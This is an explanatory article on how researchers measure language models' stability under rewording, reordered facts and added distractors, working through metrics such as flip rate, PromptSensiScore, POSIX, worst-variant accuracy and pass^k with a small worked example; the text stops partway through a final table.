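# Measuring how robust language models are to rewording, reordering and distractors

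## What robustness to harmless changes means

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its robustness to harmless changes is the degree to which its answers hold steady when someone alters the input in a way that leaves the right answer as it was. Researchers measure this by putting one question to a model in several versions, for example:

- Original: A shop sells pencils at 2 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars. Mia buys three pencils and one notebook. How much does she pay?
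- Reworded: In a certain shop a pencil costs 2 dollars and a notebook 5 dollars. What is Mia's bill for three pencils and one notebook?
- Facts reordered: Mia buys three pencils and one notebook. The shop sells notebooks at 5 dollars and pencils at 2 dollars. How much does she pay?
- Irrelevant sentence added: A shop sells pencils at 2 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars. The shop opened twelve years ago. Mia buys three pencils and one notebook. How much does she pay?

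The answer to all four versions is 11 dollars, because they contain the same two prices and two quantities and ask for the same total. The shop's age doesn't affect it. If a model answers 11 to the first version and 13 to the second, its first answer is less trustworthy than it seemed. Real users all phrase things differently, so a test that uses a single wording may be a poor guide to the answers most of them will get.

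Paraphrase invariance is stability under rewording. Context-order robustness is stability under reordering parts of the input whose order carries no meaning (swapping two prices is harmless, but swapping two steps of a recipe usually isn't). Distractor robustness is how well accuracy holds up when someone adds distractors, meaning text that is irrelevant to the correct answer. Exam writers, however, use "distractor" to mean a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

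### How researchers test a language model

A test, or benchmark, is a collection of items. An item is one question or task together with its correct answer. The shop problem and its answer, 11, make one item, and the four versions above are variants of it. A template is the instruction wording or layout that testers use for every item, such as "Answer with a number only" followed by the question on a new line. Rewording the template therefore affects the whole test, not just one item.

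The model then replies in free text, perhaps "She pays $11.00", and a grader decides whether the reply is correct. The grader can be a fixed rule or a second language model. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. For mathematics, they converted equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 to one standard form. Without such a conversion, a grader would record a change of answer where only the notation had changed.

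A model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and chance can affect which token comes next. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the correct token "11" has probability 0.6 and the wrong token "13" has 0.4. On average, the model answers 13 in four runs out of ten at temperature 1, and in about three at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the probability of the wrong answer, and testers therefore treat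 "temperature zero" and greedy decoding as the same thing.

If a test yields 11 for the original and 13 for the reworded version, the difference may be due to luck under random sampling rather than the wording. Faghih and colleagues decoded deterministically for this reason, but greedy decoding doesn't remove chance altogether. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies varied because of the way servers process requests in batches. With software that made the computation independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the variation left at temperature zero occurs only on the few items where two answers are almost tied.

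Of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 offer no temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Each reply from these models is a single random sample from the replies they could give.

Greedy decoding also hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. If a rewording lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.55 to 0.45, repeated sampling shows a small decline, whereas greedy decoding shows the answer changing from right to wrong. *GYROval* quotes a related warning from Miller, who advises against testing at temperature zero because it may turn randomness within items into larger differences between them.

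### The invariance requirement

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and T for a harmless change, so that T(x) is the changed input. The requirement is then

f(x) = f(T(x))

for every input x in the test. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, give a definition of this form, in which the equals sign stands for sameness of meaning: "11 dollars" and "eleven dollars" count as equal. They also say what qualifies as a harmless T. Any correct solution to the original problem must remain correct for the changed one, and the other way round. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a more practical criterion, under which a change is harmless if it leaves the expected answer alone and removes no information that the question needs. Whether a given rewording meets either standard takes separate checking.

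One useful T leaves the text unchanged. De Zarzà and colleagues include this "identity" change among their eight because a model that samples at random may give two different answers to the same text. These differences set a baseline, and only instability beyond it can be attributed to a rewording.

The idea comes from software engineering. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way of knowing the right output, but many programs don't have one. Metamorphic testing, which the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chen, avoids this problem by comparing several runs. The tester specifies a relation between inputs and a relation that should then hold between outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a fault as a case where the first relation holds and the second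 fails. A tester who gets 11 and 13 for two versions of the shop problem knows, without solving it, that at least one answer is wrong.

Without the right answer, a tester can check that f(x) = f(T(x)) but not that the program is useful. A program that replies "yes" to every input satisfies the equation for every x and every T. To catch it, a tester needs changes that should alter the answer, because its reply will stay the same. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) has a simple example for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative: changing "The movie was good" to "The movie was not good" should reverse the verdict. In the shop problem, adding a fourth pencil should bring the bill to 13 dollars.

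### Consistent, correct, and correct consistently

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gave the clearest early demonstration that these are three separate properties. The researchers tested BERT and related models, which fill in a missing word and date from before the chatbot era. They wrote 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___", and limited the models to plausible answers. They then scored each model in three ways on the 31 kinds of fact that have a single right answer. For comparison, they included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact.

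| | Correct in the original wording | Pairs of wordings that get the same answer | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy (most common answer) | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |

Like the program that always says "yes", the dummy is perfectly consistent, and it has the worst accuracy in the table. Yet it narrowly beats RoBERTa-large on the share of facts correct in every wording. BERT-large answered about 48% of the facts correctly in the original wording, about 30% in every wording and 65.7% in at least one wording, so how many of them it "knows" depends on what counts as knowing. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the share correct at least once and the share correct every time the "reliability gap".

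BERT-large's answers to three questions, each asked in three wordings, show that consistency and correctness are separate properties. Asked who made Yahoo! Messenger, it answered Microsoft every time, which is consistent but wrong. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it answered Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg, and only Amsterdam is right. For the developer of iCloud, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony, which are all wrong. A grader that records only right or wrong gives the three iCloud answers the same mark, so the score doesn't show that the answer changed with the wording.

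Consistency and correctness tend to go together in real models. Elazar and colleagues found correlations between them of 0.67 to 0.82. For facts that BERT-large got right at least once, its answers matched on 65.2% of the pairs of wordings, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right. A model that learns more facts will therefore probably look more consistent too, even if nobody has worked on how it handles paraphrases.

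The best current models answer most easy prompts correctly but are less reliable across groups of related prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related tasks. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. The tasks in a family need not share an answer, so this is evidence about reliability in general and only indirectly about paraphrase invariance.

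### Natural variation, adversaries and the early measurements

Prompts vary naturally because people misspell words, phrase the same request in their own way and paste in more text than they need. An adversary searches for the version of a prompt that makes a particular model fail. Both kinds of change can leave the right answer the same, but a score on natural variation estimates how often ordinary users will run into trouble, while an adversarial score shows how many failures a determined search can find.

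In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, scoring them by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. They added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For example, they turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution" by replacing key words with near neighbours or opposites and inserting a fake answer. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer, which left up to five sentences per question.

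In the adversarial condition, the researchers tried all of these on the model and kept the one that hurt most. Average F1 over sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a second condition they picked one sentence at random, with no reference to the model, and the sixteen scores averaged about 47. Most of the damage, then, needed no search. (Even the random sentence was built to look like the question, so it was a good deal nastier than a remark about the age of a shop.)

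People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with a random sentence added and 79.5 in the worst-of-several condition. Jia and Liang attribute much of the last drop to ordinary mistakes, because if five groups of people answer even the unaltered question, there is a fair chance that one group gets it wrong. Such mistakes will lower any score that keeps the worst of several attempts.

They also distinguished two kinds of failure. A model that changes its answer after a paraphrase is too sensitive to wording. The reading systems were instead too stable, treating a sentence about NBC and foreign television as if it were about ABC and domestic television. Training a model to ignore differences in wording could make this second failure worse.

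*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought metamorphic testing into routine use for language software with a method and tool called CheckList. CheckList pairs invariance tests with directional tests, in which the output should change in a known direction. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped one place name for another in a tweet. When the researchers added a hostile phrase such as "You are lame", the service rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Two models trained to spot duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa, had nearly equal accuracy on the standard benchmark (91.1% and 91.3%), but BERT failed to recognise a question and its simple paraphrase as duplicates 69% of the time, compared with 25% for RoBERTa.

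Elazar and colleagues followed in 2021 with their study of factual answers. In 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, compared 30 models and included robustness as one of its standard measures. It scored robustness by the worst result for each item across a set of altered versions. The alterations were mild, natural changes such as misspellings and capitalisation. HELM left out adversarial search because it takes too many queries to each model. For two of the datasets, it also used existing sets of altered items in which the right answer changes.

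Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across the HELM models, though the most accurate model was not always the most robust. The largest drop highlighted in the HELM paper was for TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, it had the third-best accuracy of all the models, 72.6%, but its worst-case score was 38.9%.

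## Scores for agreement, spread and variance across variants

Testing a model on several versions of each item produces a grid of results, with a row for each item and a column for each version. Some scores compare the column totals, while others count how often the answer changes within each row. The same model can appear robust by one kind of score and not by the other.

Suppose a model answers five multiple-choice questions under three templates. Each question has four options, A to D, which stay in the same order throughout.

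| Item | Correct option | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Right (1) or wrong (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | D | D | A | D | 1 0 1 |
| 3 | A | C | A | A | 0 1 1 |
| 4 | C | C | C | B | 1 1 0 |
| 5 | B | A | A | C | 0 0 0 |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% | |

The model's total score is three under every template, but only item 1 gets the same answer each time. Items 2, 3 and 4 are right under some templates and wrong under others, and the answer to item 5 changes but is always wrong.

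In the formulas below, N is the number of items (5) and K is the number of variants of each item (3). Y_ij is 1 if the answer to item i under template j is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

### Comparing whole-test scores

Average accuracy is the mean of all fifteen results:

A = (sum of all Y_ij) / (N × K) = 9/15 = 60%

A model that always got items 1 to 3 right and items 4 and 5 wrong would have the same average, so this score doesn't show whether a model gets the same items right on every variant.

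The usual next step is to compute the accuracy A_j under each template and see how much the results differ:

spread = highest A_j − lowest A_j = 60% − 60% = 0

standard deviation = square root of the mean of (A_j − A)² = 0

Performance spread is the difference between a model's scores on its best and worst templates. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) credits the measure to Sclar and colleagues, who named it. Adding more templates can widen the spread but never narrow it. If nine templates score 60% and a tenth scores 30%, the spread is 30 points but the standard deviation is only 9. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports the standard deviation for this reason, describing the spread as highly sensitive to outliers. However, the outlier is the relevant score for anyone whose software uses the tenth template.

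Relative drop compares a changed wording with an original one:

relative drop = 1 − (accuracy after the change / accuracy before it)

It is also 0 for any two templates in the example. Dividing by the original accuracy makes the same loss look larger in a weaker model. An 8-point fall is a relative drop of 10% for a model that starts at 80%, but 20% for one that starts at 40%. The result also depends on which wording the tester treats as the original. Romanou and colleagues therefore report two absolute figures, the fall from the original to the worst variant and the range between the best and worst variants. For Llama 3.1 70B under paraphrasing, the fall averaged about zero but the range averaged 2.4 points, because some paraphrases scored higher than the original.

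Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. A developer who builds a model into one product can choose the template and keep it, so the relevant figure is maximum performance, the accuracy under the best template. (They advise checking the chosen template on fresh items, since the winner on one sample may owe its place to luck.) For the makers of a general model, they recommend average performance over all templates. A chatbot whose users write their own prompts needs to be both capable and steady, and for this case they combine the two figures:

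saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

combined performance score = maximum × saturation

In the example, the maximum and average are both 0.60, so saturation is 1 and the combined score is 0.60. Best-variant accuracy, which differs from maximum performance, is 80% because four of the five items are right under at least one template.

The combined score can rank a less consistent model above a more consistent one with the same average. A second model that scores 90%, 60% and 30% under the three templates also averages 0.60. Its saturation is 0.70 and its combined score is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, so it beats the model that scored 60% every time. Raising the maximum while the average stays the same increases one factor of the combined score but lowers the other, saturation, by widening the gap between the best template and the average. For an average of 0.60, the combined score rises until the best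 template reaches 80%, then falls.

Mizrahi and colleagues also measure divergence for published benchmarks, most of which have one official template. Divergence is the number of standard deviations between a model's accuracy on that template and its average accuracy over the paraphrases. If the paraphrases average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, an official result of 60% has a divergence of 2 and probably overstates the model's ability.

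The other measure, Kendall's W, shows whether different templates rank a group of models in the same order. Each of m templates ranks n models, and R is the sum of one model's ranks:

W = 12 × (sum over models of (R − mean R)²) / (m² × (n³ − n))

If two templates rank three models identically, the rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and Kendall's W is 12 × 8 / (4 × 24) = 1. If the second template reverses the order, every sum is 4 and W is 0. Because W uses only the order, a swap between two models a tenth of a point apart can lower it as much as a swap between two models thirty points apart.

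All the scores so far require the correct answers, and none detects changes that cancel out. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across the paraphrases. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, accuracy was 16.9% by either method, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. Some of these differences cancelled out, while others were switches between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which do not affect accuracy.

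### Comparing answers to the same item

The flip rate compares the answers themselves. For each item, take every pair of variants and count the pairs with different answers:

flip rate = (pairs with different answers) / (all pairs of variants of the same item)

Three templates give three pairs of answers per item, or fifteen across the five items. Item 1 has no differing pairs and the other four have two each, so the flip rate is 8/15, or 53%. The remaining 47% is the probability that two different variants of an item get the same answer, which *Flip-Flop Consistency* uses as its observed agreement.

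Calculating the flip rate doesn't require correct answers, so a model that always answers A gets a perfect score, just as the dummy baseline of Elazar and colleagues was perfectly consistent. *Flip-Flop Consistency* therefore reports a measure of correctness alongside agreement.

Papers use the name "flip rate" for different quantities. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, use it for the share of items whose answer changes at least once, which is 80% in the example. Another option is to compare each variant only with the original. With template 1 as the original, five of the ten comparisons differ, or 50%. The same fifteen answers produce 50%, 53% or 80%, depending on the definition.

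The share of items with any change also grows with the number of variants, since each new one is another chance to differ. *PSF-Med* (2026) found this in models that answer questions about medical images. For MedGemma-4B on a set of chest X-rays, 4.8% of individual paraphrases got a different answer from the original question. With three paraphrases per question, 12.4% of questions had at least one change. If each paraphrase independently changed the answer 4.8% of the time, the expected share would be 13.7% for three paraphrases and 39% for ten. The rate per paraphrase stayed stable as the number of paraphrases grew, so it is safer for comparing studies. The share with any change is closer to what users would notice if they asked the same question repeatedly in different words.

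Ok and colleagues derive two limits on that share. They studied reordered answer options, but the argument works for any set of variants. An item can only affect the difference between two templates' accuracies if its answer changes, so neither that difference nor the spread can exceed the share of items with any change. A small spread can still occur with a large share, as in the example, where the spread is 0 and the share is 80%.

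The second limit comes from accuracy. An item whose answer changes must be wrong at least once, provided it has only one right answer. There are N × K × (1 − A) wrong results to go round, so

share of items with any change ≤ K × (1 − A)

A model with 95% accuracy can change its answers on at most 20% of items across four variants. This limit is lower for more accurate models, so comparing the share of changed items between a stronger and a weaker model partly repeats the comparison of their accuracies. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and this share across 41 open models and 12 tests. The limit doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the association remained in cases where the limit had no effect.

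Answers can also become stable without becoming correct. One remedy for sensitivity to option order is to ask each question with the options in a given order and again in reverse, then combine the probabilities. In one study, this made answers stable on about a third of the items where they had changed, but some of those stable answers were wrong.

### Changes in correctness and scattered answers

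Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare marks in place of answers. Their PromptSensiScore is the mean difference in correctness between pairs of variants:

S_i = (sum over pairs of |Y_ij − Y_ik|) / (number of pairs)

PromptSensiScore = mean of S_i over all items

For each of items 2, 3 and 4, two of the three template pairs have one right answer and one wrong answer. Items 1 and 5 have no such pairs, so the score is (0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0) / 5 = 0.40. This is the probability that exactly one of the two answers is right when an item and two templates are picked at random. For open-ended tasks, Y can be a quality mark between 0 and 1, and the score then measures how much reply quality varies.

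The gap between 0.40 and the flip rate of 0.53 comes from item 5, where the model switches between wrong answers, as BERT-large did with iCloud. Chatterjee and colleagues object to accuracy-based measures of sensitivity because these measures miss such switches. The switches matter to someone looking for signs of guessing, but not to someone who only needs right answers.

Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a score below 0.1 as high robustness, but note that some tasks need greater robustness. When answers are marked right or wrong, the score can reach 1 only if there are two variants. For an even number of variants K, the maximum is K / (2(K − 1)), reached when half the answers to every item are right. With the 12 prompts that Zhuo and colleagues used, the maximum is 0.55, so a score of 0.4 is nearly three-quarters of the maximum.

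Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter. Let p(c) be the share of variants that get answer c, and C the number of possible answers. For each item,

normalised entropy = −(sum over answers of p(c) × ln p(c)) / ln C

Normalized entropy is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when they spread evenly over all C options. The answers to items 2 to 5 each split two to one, which gives 0.637 / 1.386 = 0.46, and the mean over all five items is 0.37. If the answers to item 5 had been A, C and D, its normalized entropy would have been 0.79. Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases instead of the number of options, so their scores aren't on the same scale as these.

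Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, call the version above "sensitivity". Their formula takes p(c) as the average probability that the model gives to c over all the rephrasings, so the score can mix the effect of rewording with the model's uncertainty under each wording. If a model assigns 50% to each of two options under every wording, the entropy is 1 even though the wording has no effect. They largely avoid this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

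Low entropy doesn't imply accuracy. Errica and colleagues used a simple prompt to test Llama 3 70B on sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for and scientific texts by field. Sensitivity was lower for the scientific texts (0.043) than for the questions (0.127), but F1, a measure of correct classification, was also lower (0.63 versus 0.85).

A second score, consistency, compares different items in the same class. It equals 1 minus half the summed absolute differences between two items' answer distributions, averaged over pairs of items. If the model labels one question about a person "person" under every rephrasing, and another "person" under two-thirds of them and "place" under the rest, their consistency is 1 − ½ × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2/3. Computing this score requires correct labels, because the tester must know which items belong to the same class. High consistency combined with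 some sensitivity suggests that the prompt causes the same mistakes throughout a class, and rewriting it may help. Low consistency suggests that the problem is in the model.

### Splitting the variance

Results vary because some items are harder than others and because models answer some items correctly in one wording but incorrectly in another. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources with a standard variance decomposition. For marks of 0 and 1, the total variance is A × (1 − A), or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the example.

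Let p_i be the accuracy on item i across its variants. The five values are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Then:

variance between items = mean of (p_i − A)² = (0.160 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.360) / 5 = 0.107

variance within items = mean of p_i × (1 − p_i) = (0 + 2/9 + 2/9 + 2/9 + 0) / 5 = 0.133

The two parts add up to 0.24. The prompt-variance share is the part within items divided by the total:

prompt-variance share = 0.133 / 0.24 = 56%

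More than half of the variation in this model's results therefore comes from differences between versions of the same question. To combine several tests, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-item variances across tests and divide by the sum of the total variances, which gives more weight to tests with more variation.

The variance within items is the PromptSensiScore on another scale. When every item has K variants and a right-or-wrong mark,

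PromptSensiScore = (2K / (K − 1)) × variance within items

which for the example is 3 × 0.133 = 0.40. This exposes a weakness in the 0.1 threshold. The variance within items can't exceed the total, A × (1 − A), so with 12 variants any model above about 95.2% average accuracy will score below 0.1, even if all of its errors come from unstable items.

Dividing by the total variance creates the opposite problem. Suppose a stronger model gets every result in the grid right except for item 5 under template 3. Only one item now changes, compared with three before. The variance within items falls to 0.044, but the total falls further, to 0.062, and the prompt-variance share rises from 56% to 71%. A high share can mean that the model is fickle or merely that the items hardly differ in difficulty for it. It needs the absolute within-item variance next to it. (For a model that gets everything right,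 or everything wrong, the total is 0 and the share is undefined.)

Running each variant only once also inflates the within-item share of variance if the model samples its replies at random, because chance changes in correctness add to that variance. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their within-item figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### Scores from probabilities and internal interactions

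A model can give the same answer to two wordings while being much less sure of it in one of them. To capture this, the POSIX index of Chatterjee and colleagues measures how much the probability of a reply changes when another wording of the prompt takes the place of the one that produced it. For n wordings x_1 to x_n and the replies y_1 to y_n that they produced,

ψ = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × sum over i and j of (1 / L_j) × |ln(P(y_j given x_i) / P(y_j given x_j))|

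L_j is the number of tokens in reply y_j, and dividing by it keeps long replies from dominating. POSIX is the mean of ψ over all items.

If two wordings of the pencil-and-notebook problem both produce "11", the flip rate for the pair is 0. But if the model gives "11", treated as one token, a probability of 0.9 under the first wording and 0.6 under the second, each of the two comparisons contributes ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41, and ψ is 0.41.

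POSIX doesn't require reference answers and works for open-ended replies, but it gives a low (good) score to a model that is confidently and consistently wrong. It can also penalize harmless changes in how a reply is worded. For example, "eleven dollars" and "11 dollars" mean the same, but their probabilities may differ greatly from one prompt to another. The tester also needs access to the probability of any given reply, which many commercial services don't provide.

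Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look at the log probability of one token, normally the correct answer. They approximate an upper limit on how much it can change between two prompts, by multiplying two quantities:

|change in log probability| ≤ (size of the gradient) × (distance between the internal representations)

The gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in the model's internal numbers. The limit correlated strongly with PromptSensiScore, and this correlation links the internal measure to visible changes in correctness. But the derivation assumes that the two representations are close together, and in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between them grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The result is probably better read as an indicator than as a guaranteed limit.

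Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, go further inside the model's calculation. They hide different combinations of words in a multiple-choice question and record v, the log odds of the correct answer, for each combination. From these they work out what each set of words contributes jointly. For two words the interaction is

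I = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, a meaning neither word has alone. The researchers change the template slightly and compare the strongest interactions before and after. Their index, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, divides each absolute change by the average size of the two values, then averages the results across interactions. The score is 0 for an interaction that keeps its value and 2, the maximum, for one that changes sign.

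One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template became "ANSWERS", the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. In individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or changed in size by a factor of two or more.

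It is unclear how much that hidden instability matters. Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions add up exactly to the model's output for every combination of hidden words, but the same algebra works for any function of the words, so the proof doesn't show that the model reasons in these units. Their finding that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the output is better evidence. The method also takes a lot of computation, since n words have 2^n combinations, and the instability it measures doesn't affect a user who gets the same answer twice.

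### The scores side by side

| Score | Needs correct answers? | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Yes | How often is the model right over all wordings? | Any instability |
| Standard deviation across templates | Yes | How far do template scores typically lie from their mean? | Flips that cancel out |
| Spread | Yes | How much can the choice of template move the score? | Flips that cancel out; all but two templates |
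| Relative drop | Yes | What fraction of the original score is lost? | Flips that cancel out; gains under other wordings |
| Maximum performance | Yes | How good is the model with its best template? | Every other template |
| Combined performance score | Yes | Is the best template good, and close to the average? | Flips that cancel out; can favour the less steady model |
| Flip rate | No | How often do two wordings get different answers? | Consistently wrong answers |
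| Share of items with any change | No | How many items ever get a different answer? | Consistently wrong answers; how often each item changes |
| PromptSensiScore | Yes | How often is one wording right and another wrong? | Consistently wrong items; switches between wrong answers |
| Entropy of answers | No | How widely do the answers scatter? | Consistently wrong answers |
| Prompt-variance share | Yes | How much of the variation arises within items? | The absolute amount of instability |
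| POSIX | No | How much does the probability of a reply change? | Consistently wrong replies; whether two replies mean the same |
| Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity | Yes | How much do the joint effects of words change? | Whether the answer changes |

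## Worst-variant accuracy: definition, arithmetic and estimation

The phrase "worst case" can refer to two different numbers. In the five-by-three table of the previous section, every template scored 60%, so 60% is also the score of the worst template. But only item 1 was right under all three templates, which makes 20% of the items. The formulas differ in whether the minimum comes after the averaging or before it:

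worst-template accuracy = lowest value, over templates j, of (sum over items of Y_ij) / N = 60%

worst-variant accuracy = (number of items with Y_ij = 1 for every j) / N = 1/5 = 20%

best-variant accuracy = (number of items with Y_ij = 1 for at least one j) / N = 4/5 = 80%

Worst-template accuracy is the model's accuracy under the one template that scores lowest on the whole test. A developer who ships the worst of the three templates still gets 60%. Worst-variant accuracy uses the worst template for each item, as if someone who knew the model's weaknesses had picked the template question by question. It can't be higher than worst-template accuracy, because an item that is right under every template is also right under the worst one. The two are equal if every item the model gets wrong under any template is also wrong under the worst one.

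Average accuracy A limits the worst-variant score in the same way as it limits the share of items with any change:

1 − K × (1 − A) ≤ worst-variant accuracy ≤ A

A model that averages 95% over four variants must have a worst-variant accuracy between 80% and 95%. The table's average is 60% over three variants, so the lower limit is below zero and uninformative.

This score has many names. Faghih and colleagues write it as A_strict and call it "reliable" or "conservative" accuracy. Liu, Go and colleagues call it "worst-case accuracy" and write it as A_min in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026). Cheng, Zhang and Qiu call it "All-permutation Correct Accuracy" in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), and note that Zong and colleagues applied the same rule in 2024. It is also called "macro accuracy", though in classification that phrase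 usually means an average over classes. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues propose a separate measure for medical models, "Worst-Case Instability", which measures how fragile correctness is on individual questions.

### Retention and best-variant accuracy

Liu and colleagues compare models of different strength by the share of average accuracy that survives in the worst case:

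retention = worst-variant accuracy / average accuracy = 20 / 60 = 33%

Cheng and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text, 191 multiple-choice questions with the options in every possible order. Its accuracy averaged 40.3%, but it answered only 14 questions (7.3%) correctly in every order, a retention of 18%.

Like other measures of stability, retention gives a perfect score to the dummy baseline of Elazar and colleagues. It also tends to rise with accuracy for purely arithmetical reasons. With four variants, retention must be at least 84% when average accuracy is 95%, but it can fall to zero when average accuracy is 70%.

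Best-variant accuracy has a different problem, which is that lucky guesses can inflate it. On a four-option test, someone who guesses at random on ten variants of each item gets at least one right on 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, of the items. It would therefore be a mistake to use best-variant accuracy on such a test as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows. Faghih and colleagues interpret it this way because a model that answers correctly in one wording must have the knowledge, which is reasonable for the free-text questions they used, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

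### Success on every one of k attempts

People who test agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) use a closely related score called pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this score and applied it to agents serving customers of an online shop or an airline. A second language model played the customer, who might want to return or exchange an item. After each conversation, a program checked that the database matched the one correct outcome and that the agent had told the customer what they needed to know. GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

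The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test every attempt and keep one that works. A shop can't do this once its agent has cancelled a customer's order. Pass^k corresponds to worst-variant accuracy and pass@k to best-variant accuracy, with repeated attempts in place of variants. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends reading them together, since a pass^k far below pass@k suggests success depends heavily on chance.

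Pass^k normally uses the same input for every trial, whereas worst-variant accuracy uses different versions of it. The distinction is less clear in τ-bench, because the simulated customer generates new wording for each conversation. A low pass^8 there may come from randomness in the agent's replies, the customer's wording, or both.

If every retail task had the same 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would have a probability of 0.61^8, or 2%. The measured 25% is much higher because some tasks were nearly always successful and others nearly always failed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule. Suppose the attempts share some hidden condition that sets their probability of success, p, and are otherwise independent. Then

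pass^k = mean of p^k ≥ (mean of p)^k

with equality if p never varies. A large gap between the two sides is a sign that the attempts are not independent draws with one common success rate.

Yao and colleagues also show how to estimate pass^k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. For each task, they divide the number of ways to choose k successes by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

estimate for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

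where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c, and is zero if c is less than k. The same formula works for variants. In the five-by-three table, the numbers of correct variants are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0. For k = 2, item 1 contributes 1, items 2 to 4 contribute 1/3 each and item 5 contributes 0, for a mean of 40%. The table's score is therefore 60% for one variant, 40% for two and 20% for three.

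*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, gives this estimator alongside a simpler one, (c/n)^k. The simpler one yields 47% for k = 2 in the table, which is too high because it allows the same variant to be drawn twice, and two draws of the same variant always give the same result.

### How the number of variants drives the score

Three imaginary models all have an average accuracy of 95%. The first has a 95% chance of being right on each variant of each item, independently of the other variants and items. The second is always right on 90% of items and has a 50% chance of being right on each variant of the other 10%. The third is always right on 95% of items and always wrong on the rest.

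| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance on every variant | 95% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| Always right on 90% of items, even chance on the rest | 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
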